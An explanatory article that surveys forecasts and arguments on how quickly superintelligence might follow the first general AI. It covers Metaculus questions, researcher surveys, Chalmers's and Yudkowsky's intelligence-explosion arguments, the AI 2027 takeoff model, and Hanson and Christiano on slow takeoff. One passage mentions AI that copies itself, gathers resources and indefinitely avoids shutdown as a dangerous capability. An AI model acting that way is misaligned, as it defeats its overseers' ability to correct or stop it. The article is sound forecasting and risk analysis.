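# How long after the first general AI will superintelligence follow?

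## What is being timed, and what forecasters and researchers estimate

General AI, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is an AI better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and some authors add physical tasks. People who expect both to arrive disagree about how much calendar time will separate the first general AI from the first superintelligence, with estimates ranging from days to decades. If the gap is only days, hardly anyone outside the company that built the first general AI could respond before something far more capable followed. A gap of decades would give governments time to try out rules, see some of them fail and write better ones.

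In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a short gap. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

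Writers now call Good's mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Takeoff, a broader term, means the rise of AI from about human level to far above it, whatever the cause.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "slow takeoff" in a different sense, which is compatible with a gap of a few years.) Bostrom also proposed a formula for the speed:

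rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by skill. Human researchers supply it at first, and later the AI itself can. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose the AI does most of the research on itself, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If it rises faster than that, progress slows even though better and better AI is doing the work. Making a forecast with the formula requires values for optimization power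 and recalcitrance, and neither has an agreed unit. The dispute is over whether the remaining problems get harder faster than the researchers, human and artificial, get better.

An estimate of "two years" means little unless its author defines the start and end points. Bostrom's takeoff starts when an AI matches an ordinary adult who has the usual tools and information, and it ends at an AI far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Many later authors chose other endpoints. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, build their forecasts around a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

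### The Metaculus question

Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of its users, hosts an unusually exact version of the question. A user named casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how soon the first superintelligent AI would follow "weak AGI". The starting line comes from an older question by another user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Weak AGI is a single system that can pass four tests, all of them within reach of a typical college-educated person:

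- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges chat by text and try to tell programs from people.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
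- It learns the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The timed period ends when an AI exists that can match the best humans in the relevant field at any task humans could do in 2021. Examples include top-level e-sports and physical sports, preparing and serving food, psychotherapy, Nobel-level science, original art, and software and AI design. The AI may do all this itself or design sub-agents for it, so a robot that beats professional footballers doesn't need to know brain surgery if another sub-agent can perform it. The AI also doesn't need every skill from the outset, provided it can learn or invent any skill it lacks in less than seven days, with internet access and the computing resources normal for AIs of its time.

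The low starting point and the very high end point both lengthen the measured time. It covers at least three stretches: from an AI that passes the four tests to one that does the full range of human cognitive work, from there to one that beats the best humans at that work, and from there to one that can also cook and play football at the top level. The last stretch may overlap with the others if robots improve early. Most people mean only the middle stretch when they talk about the gap. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of how AI will develop could therefore give different answers, such as "ten months" for the middle stretch and "four years" for the whole.

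The SAT condition could instead shorten the measured time. Developers train large models on much of the public web, where old exams are easy to find, so a model that would get every answer right might still fail the condition because of its training data. Timing would then start only after AI had gone well past the level that the four tests were meant to capture.

The median Metaculus forecast for the time between the first general AI and superintelligence has fallen by more than a third in under two years. In autumn 2024 Metaculus showed a median of 48 months. By November 2024 the median for the question from casens was 42.2 months. It fell to 29.9 months in July 2025, rose to 32.6 in late October 2025, and was 28.1 in 2026, when 357 people had made forecasts.

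The spread is much larger than the drop. In 2026 the middle half of the distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months (almost ten years), compared with about 12 to 142 months in November 2024. The tails were also lopsided. In July 2025 Metaculus showed a 1.2% chance of a gap shorter than 0.033 months (about a day) and a 12.1% chance of one longer than 600 months (fifty years). Its forecasters therefore gave very little weight to Bostrom's fast takeoff.

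Barnett's question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* allows a rough check on how much the physical tasks matter. It counts from the same starting point but asks about a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world, so it presumably would not need physical skills such as playing football. The median forecast was 19.7 months in late 2024 and 22.4 in October 2025. The October median for all-round superintelligence was about ten months longer than the one for an oracle, and a year earlier the gap was more than twice that. Perhaps forecasters had become more hopeful about robots, but the oracle question drew only 240 people, against 332 for the other one, and a difference between two crowds' medians is weak evidence.

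### Do the Metaculus dates fit together?

Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general AI", without the word "weak". According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio files as well as text. It must also show robotic abilities and do well on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and APPS, a test of programming. A superintelligent AI, as Metaculus defines it, matches the best humans at any task or can learn to within a week, so it would meet all these requirements. By Metaculus's definitions, then, superintelligence can't come more than a week before general AI.

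The medians imply that superintelligence will arrive before the stricter form of general AI. In 2026 the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for the stricter form, 38 months later. Adding the 28.1 months to the weak AGI date puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the stricter general AI, which it ought to surpass in every respect.

This need not mean that anyone is contradicting themselves, because medians do not add up the way single dates do. Suppose that three futures are equally likely:

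| | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, long wait | year 1 | year 11 | 10 years |
| Early start, short wait | year 1 | year 2 | 1 year |
| Late start, short wait | year 10 | year 11 | 1 year |

Adding the median wait of one year to the median date for weak AGI, year 1, gives year 2, but the median date for superintelligence is year 11. General AI could come six months before superintelligence in all three futures, and the median date for general AI would still be more than eight years after year 2. The questions were also answered by different groups of people. About 1,900 forecasters gave a date for general AI, but only 357 estimated the wait in months, and those 357 may well be especially interested in short gaps.

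The mismatch still counts against taking the 28 months literally. A forecaster who took the definition of superintelligence literally, including sport and cooking, would naturally start from the date for the stricter general AI, which already requires some robotics, and add time, giving a gap of more than 38 months. It is more likely that many people skim the detailed definitions and answer based on what the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" bring to mind.

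The history of the two questions is consistent with that explanation. The mismatch was far larger on 30 October 2025, when the page for Anthony's weak-AGI question showed general AI arriving 68 months after weak AGI and superintelligence 32.8 months after it, which would put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. As late as February 2026, the median for the stricter general AI question was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki. That median then moved about two and a half years earlier, while the estimated time from weak AGI to superintelligence ended up less than five months below its October level. If forecasters were calculating that time from the strict definitions, such a large change in the general AI date should have affected it too. The 28-month figure is best read as a crowd's guess about two loosely understood milestones. It still has some value as evidence, and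 it points to a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

### Surveys of researchers

Researchers who build or study AI have answered similar questions, mostly with longer times in mind. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a questionnaire that they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their starting line was "high-level machine intelligence", an AI that equals or beats a typical human at most of the jobs people do. Respondents were to assume that it would exist at some point, and then to say how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years, machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. These were the median answers:

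| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People usually quote the bottom row of this survey, but 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI, and they gave by far the highest numbers. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of general AI at about 50%. The survey asked about only two horizons, so its results can't distinguish a gap of three years from one of twenty-five. A gap under two years was a minority view in every group. The survey was taken a decade before the current generation of models and is now mainly useful as a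 record of where opinion started.

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran much larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines outperform humans at every task, which many people would call superintelligence, or something close to it. Müller and Bostrom use the same phrase for the start of the period being timed, so subtracting a date in one survey from a date in the other doesn't give a meaningful estimate of how long that period will last.

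Researchers now expect machines to outperform humans at every task sooner than they did a few years ago. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, the year was 2047. A change of wording can't explain this 12-year shift, since the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were nearly identical to those of the year before. AI Impacts reports the newest survey, from 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

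Within a single survey, though, the wording of a question can shift the forecast by decades. AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and in 2023 the 50% date for that was 2116, 69 years after the date for outperforming humans at every task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, read the later date as including economic deployment as well as capability. Even so, a 69-year gap is hard to defend, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and it is unclear what would be left to automate once machines did every task better. The gap is stranger still because the same survey's respondents gave roughly even odds to an intelligence explosion after AI could do every task. Most likely, people picture a particular job, such as nurse or judge, when asked about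 occupations but not when asked about tasks.

Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition is fixed. That is several times the Metaculus median for the gap. They do not attribute all disagreement to definitions, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

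Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This record is a good reason to doubt late dates for general AI, but a weaker reason to doubt long estimates of the gap between general AI and superintelligence. If AI progresses faster than people expect, both arrive sooner, and the time between them could shrink, stay the same or even grow.

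### Interviews about the intelligence explosion

Surveys collect numbers but rarely the reasons behind them. The best recent source for reasons is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited from the leading AI companies, universities and a few other places. They defined an intelligence explosion for participants as a process in which AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, each time faster and better than the last, so that capabilities grow exponentially. Under this definition, the process sustains itself past a certain point and no longer requires humans.

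Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power. These findings are compatible because AI could do AI research, and the results could feed back into better AI, without the loop running fast. The definition leaves open the doubling time of exponential growth. A doubling time of a month would produce something like Good's explosion, while a doubling time of five years would produce decades of steady improvement. One researcher at a frontier company expected the change to be gradual and objected to the idea that there would be a single day when somebody gets self-improvement to work. Another, also at a frontier company, likened what lies beyond self-improvement to an event horizon, past which nothing is visible.

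The 25 agreed more about the danger than about the speed, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher can hold either view and still expect many years between the first general AI and superintelligence.

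Views differed most clearly between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental steps, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs first and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers said they had watched progress from close up and had seen one objection after another turn out false. Academics work in a field with decades of broken promises, and one told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies that depend on investors' money have a motive to exaggerate.

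The interviewers spoke to 25 people, ten of whom they found through personal networks and recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The split is more informative, because the people close to the work also have a financial stake in it. The counts don't show whether their confidence comes from that closeness or from the stake.

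## The case for months

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. What Chalmers calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

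1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ by asking how people will build AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm, they can get something smarter by improving the algorithm or training it for longer. Some methods can't be extended this way. For example, humans already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at having children wouldn't produce geniuses.

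The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. That step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows almost 14,000-fold after a hundred generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers himself raised diminishing returns as a way the thesis could fail. The philosopher David Thorstad finds the main arguments for an intelligence explosion weak, in a paper described in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*.

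None of this establishes how soon superintelligence would follow. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too. A shorter time requires a further premise, such as that AI designers will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of their designers' working time, and that the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years, which is still longer than months. Anyone who expects months has to believe either that very few steps separate human-level AI from superintelligence or that AI will complete each step very quickly.

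### A new design makes the jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay and the reaction needed them to keep going. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

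The delay before reinvestment matters just as much for an AI. An AI that rewrites its own code can use each gain immediately, but one that depends on better chips has to wait for someone to build a factory. An improvement of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to work on its software first and chip factories much later.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are high is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection works by random mutation, without foresight, yet it doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. No number of chimpanzees could do one human's intellectual work, so he concludes that a better mind is worth more than a larger number of minds. He also thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the best possible design, since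 most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

The fossil record, which Yudkowsky admits is hard to quantify, is evidence about whether improvements get harder, but it provides little evidence about how many days an AI would need for each one. Some of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also come from a one-time gain, the ability to pass on accumulated knowledge, and today's AI already learns from that knowledge. Yudkowsky himself says that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

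MIRI's *The Problem* adds that digital hardware has advantages over the brain. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. The institute's best example of AI passing quickly through human level is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch and could beat every human after three days. Go is a favourable case, though, because a program can practise against itself at great speed and the rules settle who won, while most scientific questions have no such automatic score.

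Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a short gap even without recursive self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm to ever reach superintelligence. In his view, the human cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. He expects that once somebody finds an artificial equivalent, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run an AI at human level and human speed. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which a team of thirty could finish in a year at most. He reads AI 2027 as assuming millions of person-years for the same step.

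Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes take a long time to discover. His argument is weaker on language models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent AI achievements that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Neither meets Byrnes's standard for general AI, which includes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. But if language models do reach general AI first, the short gap he predicts may never happen. Byrnes expects to wait perhaps 5 to 25 years for general AI and hardly any time after that for superintelligence, so predicting a short gap doesn't require predicting that general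 AI will arrive soon.

### Automated researchers compress years of work

The gap could be short even without an unknown algorithm, if AI can do ordinary AI research in enormous quantities. The researcher Carl Shulman has modelled this as a workforce that multiplies itself. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated the size of that workforce in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A leading company had a few hundred researchers at the time. He calculated that such a company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, based on the number of chips he expected by 2027 and a rough guess that humans think at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. He added that each might work at 10 or even 100 times human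 speed soon afterwards.

Algorithms were then improving about threefold a year, meaning that each year they needed about a third as much computing power for the same result. Ten years at that rate is roughly a 100,000-fold improvement, about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by Aschenbrenner's estimate. He thinks the automated researchers could make that much progress in a year or less, at least ten times as fast as the humans did. A tenfold speed-up is modest for a million times more research effort, since it requires each tenfold increase in effort to raise the pace by only 47%.

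Aschenbrenner regards the shortage of computing power for experiments as the most serious obstacle, because the new researchers would have to share roughly the same chips. He expects them to waste far less of it. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He credits James Bradbury with the best objection, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet add little to progress at the leading companies. Aschenbrenner also allows that the last 10% of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay the explosion by a couple of years. That delay would come before full automation, so it would postpone superintelligence without necessarily lengthening the gap between general AI and superintelligence.

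Tom Davidson, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with an economic model of AI research. His best guess was that AI would go from matching professionals at essentially all cognitive tasks to far surpassing humans at them in less than a year, unless humanity chose to go slower. The main reason was again the huge supply of AI labour. Davidson's better-known estimate is longer because it covers an earlier period. He gave about even odds that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

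His model also implies a smaller explosion than Aschenbrenner's. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that the model gave a 65% chance that progress would accelerate through software alone after full automation. In the median case, that acceleration would increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Whether that is enough for superintelligence depends on how much each tenfold increase improves AI's abilities.

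### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote their forecast to support the scenario AI 2027. They held the computing power for training fixed and asked how far better software could go. Their forecast has four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 of them for each of its human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.
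- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the company's median researcher, by a factor of two.
- A superintelligence has a similar twofold margin over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take humans without help from AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research.

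| Step | Humans alone (median) | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no wait at all | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The first row shows how the division works. At a constant 5 times human speed, four years of work would take 0.8 years, and at 25 times it would take 0.16 years. The true figure lies in between, because the speed-up grows as the AI improves. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, the time is

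(human-only time / starting speed-up) × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

where g is the final speed-up divided by the starting one. Here g is 5, so the result is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61, or 0.40 years. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher brings the median down to about 0.3 years, just under four months. The same formula gives the published medians for the other two rows. In total, 118 years of human research shrink to about one year.

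The human-only times account for diminishing returns. Humans would have done an estimated 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the median researcher at a leading company, and 15 years by the time it becomes a superhuman researcher. Total effort would therefore have grown by a factor of 1.5. The next jump is defined as twice as large, so total effort must grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to almost 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

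The speed-ups are less well supported. To get the figure of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined running every researcher 30 times as fast on the same chips. They estimated, from small informal polls and an adjustment of their own, that each researcher would then get only 22% as much done per hour of thought, for a gain of about 7-fold. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then cut the result roughly in half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. That gave 26. A second method, based on a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies, gave 24. The agreement between them is weak evidence, since both methods use the same factor of 2.5. A third method gave 417, but they gave it little weight because it felt too high.

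Errors in the human-only times could change the forecast more than errors in the speed-ups. If every speed-up were half as large, the whole process would take about two years. The human-only times are far less certain, and for the last step the authors' 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They also asked professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch about the first two steps, and those forecasters gave somewhat longer times, 0.55 years and 1 year. Both forecasts start from an AI that automates coding, which probably comes before general AI. The gap between general AI and superintelligence would then be shorter than the total.

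### How the authors revised it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this calculation. In the new model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best humans in research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself without human help. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher within months, and in others the acceleration peters out until more chips arrive.

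The revision moved the date of full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. The gap between full coding automation and superintelligence changed less. Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would be under a year and a 60% chance that it would be under three years. The model produced lower figures with his settings, 26% and 43%, partly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

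Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. They found that measures such as benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised that figure to about 75%. If everything in the scenario ran at 65% of its speed, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the takeoff would be slower as well as later, which is a strong assumption because the 2025 data predate the automation of research by AI. Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was still about one year, and Lifland's was about two. They disagreed more about when coding would be fully automated, which Kokotajlo expected in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s.

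The forecast arrival dates then became earlier again. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

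The paper also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It defines this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Many people would already call that superintelligence, though the paper sets a higher bar. If this AI and the superhuman AI researcher both arrive during 2027, less than a year will separate them.

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the authors' predicted arrival dates moved by years in both directions, while their estimates of the takeoff's length stayed at around one or two years. This stability is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research. New data could shift the dates, but the length estimates still rested mostly on judgment.

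### What the companies expect

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. He said it was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*). In that passage, Altman presented superintelligence as the next project after AGI but did not say how long it would take to get from one to the other.

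Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called himself "a believer in exponentials" in an interview that MIRI quotes, and thought AI could reach the company's fourth safety level between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with, among other things, AI that can copy itself, gather resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down. His forecast is about when a dangerous ability will arrive, so it doesn't imply a short gap between general AI and superintelligence.

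Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including co-founder Shane Legg, address the gap directly but do not commit to a length. They set a high bar for superintelligence, defining it as more capable than large organisations of humans. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as chips improve 1.5-fold, spending rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. They leave open whether ability will keep pace with effective compute or fall far behind it. They expect obstacles to slow any intelligence explosion eventually, but AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and they consider it unknown at what point those obstacles will take hold.

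## The case for years or decades

People give different reasons for expecting a gap of years or decades. Some expect AI to improve through many small advances spread across the whole economy. Others expect one slow step in the research to hold back all the fast ones, and still others doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible. The best-known argument for a "slow takeoff" is mostly about the years before general AI, and its author now thinks superintelligence could follow general AI within a year.

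### Many small improvements

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a rise in ability that is both fast and local. In a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, he says that the rise takes weeks or hours and leaves the AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, many people improve many technologies over decades, each technology gives others a starting point, and there is no single moment when the change happens.

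Hanson restated his case in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he thought the dispute came down to how many powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered, and how much each is worth. If a few are enormous, the first team to find one could build an AI that finds the next faster than all its rivals combined. Hanson considers such insights rare. Researchers who study innovation have found that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that more widely useful innovations need more small ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he expects progress in it to be especially piecemeal. A secretive project would then have to make more progress alone than all the projects that share their work make together.

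Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human lead over chimpanzees. Hanson answered that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, which doesn't require a greatly superior brain design. He also thought most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale.

Large language models fit part of this account, since their makers relied heavily on more computing power and more text. But Hanson also expected progress to come from many firms trading specialised software, whereas a handful of companies have built systems that handle a wide range of tasks. As late as 2014, he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities.

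Even if Hanson is right that gains will be widely shared, they could come quickly. His 2000 study of economic history found that farming and then industry each made the economy grow about a hundred times faster. He took this as weak evidence that a future economy might double in days. An economy that doubled every ten days would double 36 times in a year, even with no single project in the lead. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that extending a trend cannot replace a causal account of what AI would do. The same objection applies to anyone who uses this history to predict a short gap.

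One company could also stay ahead for decades while AI improves slowly. A fast, local takeoff doesn't need the secret insight that Hanson doubts. In the AI 2027 forecast, a company pulls ahead because it has enough chips to run a huge number of automated researchers.

### Gradual progress before general AI

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, proposed a test for a slow takeoff. According to AI Impacts, takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years.

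Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build the worse one first. An AI slightly worse than general AI would have almost as large an effect on the world, so the upheaval should begin well before general AI arrives. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano's test doesn't measure the gap between general AI and superintelligence. Suppose output doubles between 2028 and 2032, general AI arrives in 2032, superintelligence follows three months later, and output then doubles within a year. This would be a slow takeoff. By the same test, a takeoff would be fast if superintelligence took fifteen years to follow general AI, but laws kept AI out of most of the economy until the end, when output suddenly doubled in a year.

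Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over the test in 2021. Christiano expected AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, overtake the human contribution, and then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. At one point he suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, the infinite series of doublings would take twelve months. This was a sketch, not a forecast, but even in this "slow" scenario a gap of decades seems unlikely.

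Yudkowsky replied that a gradual change can have an abrupt result. He returned to the nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out at 0.999 new neutrons for each old one and keeps growing at 1.001. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself might therefore come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it. He also doubted that there would be any warning in the economy. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, he said, and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so better design tools would barely change economic output. Christiano answered that large jumps become rarer as a technology turns into an industry and people invest heavily in every possible improvement.

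Christiano and Yudkowsky have each been partly right so far. Christiano predicted that gradually better coding assistants would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened, and AI companies now rely on such tools. But as Yudkowsky expected, world output is still nowhere near doubling in four years.

In 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, with "a real chance that it's months". He had never claimed that the later stages would be slow, and he saw no reason to expect strong technical obstacles right around human level. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether self-improvement has a sharp threshold. Christiano expected AI to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it.

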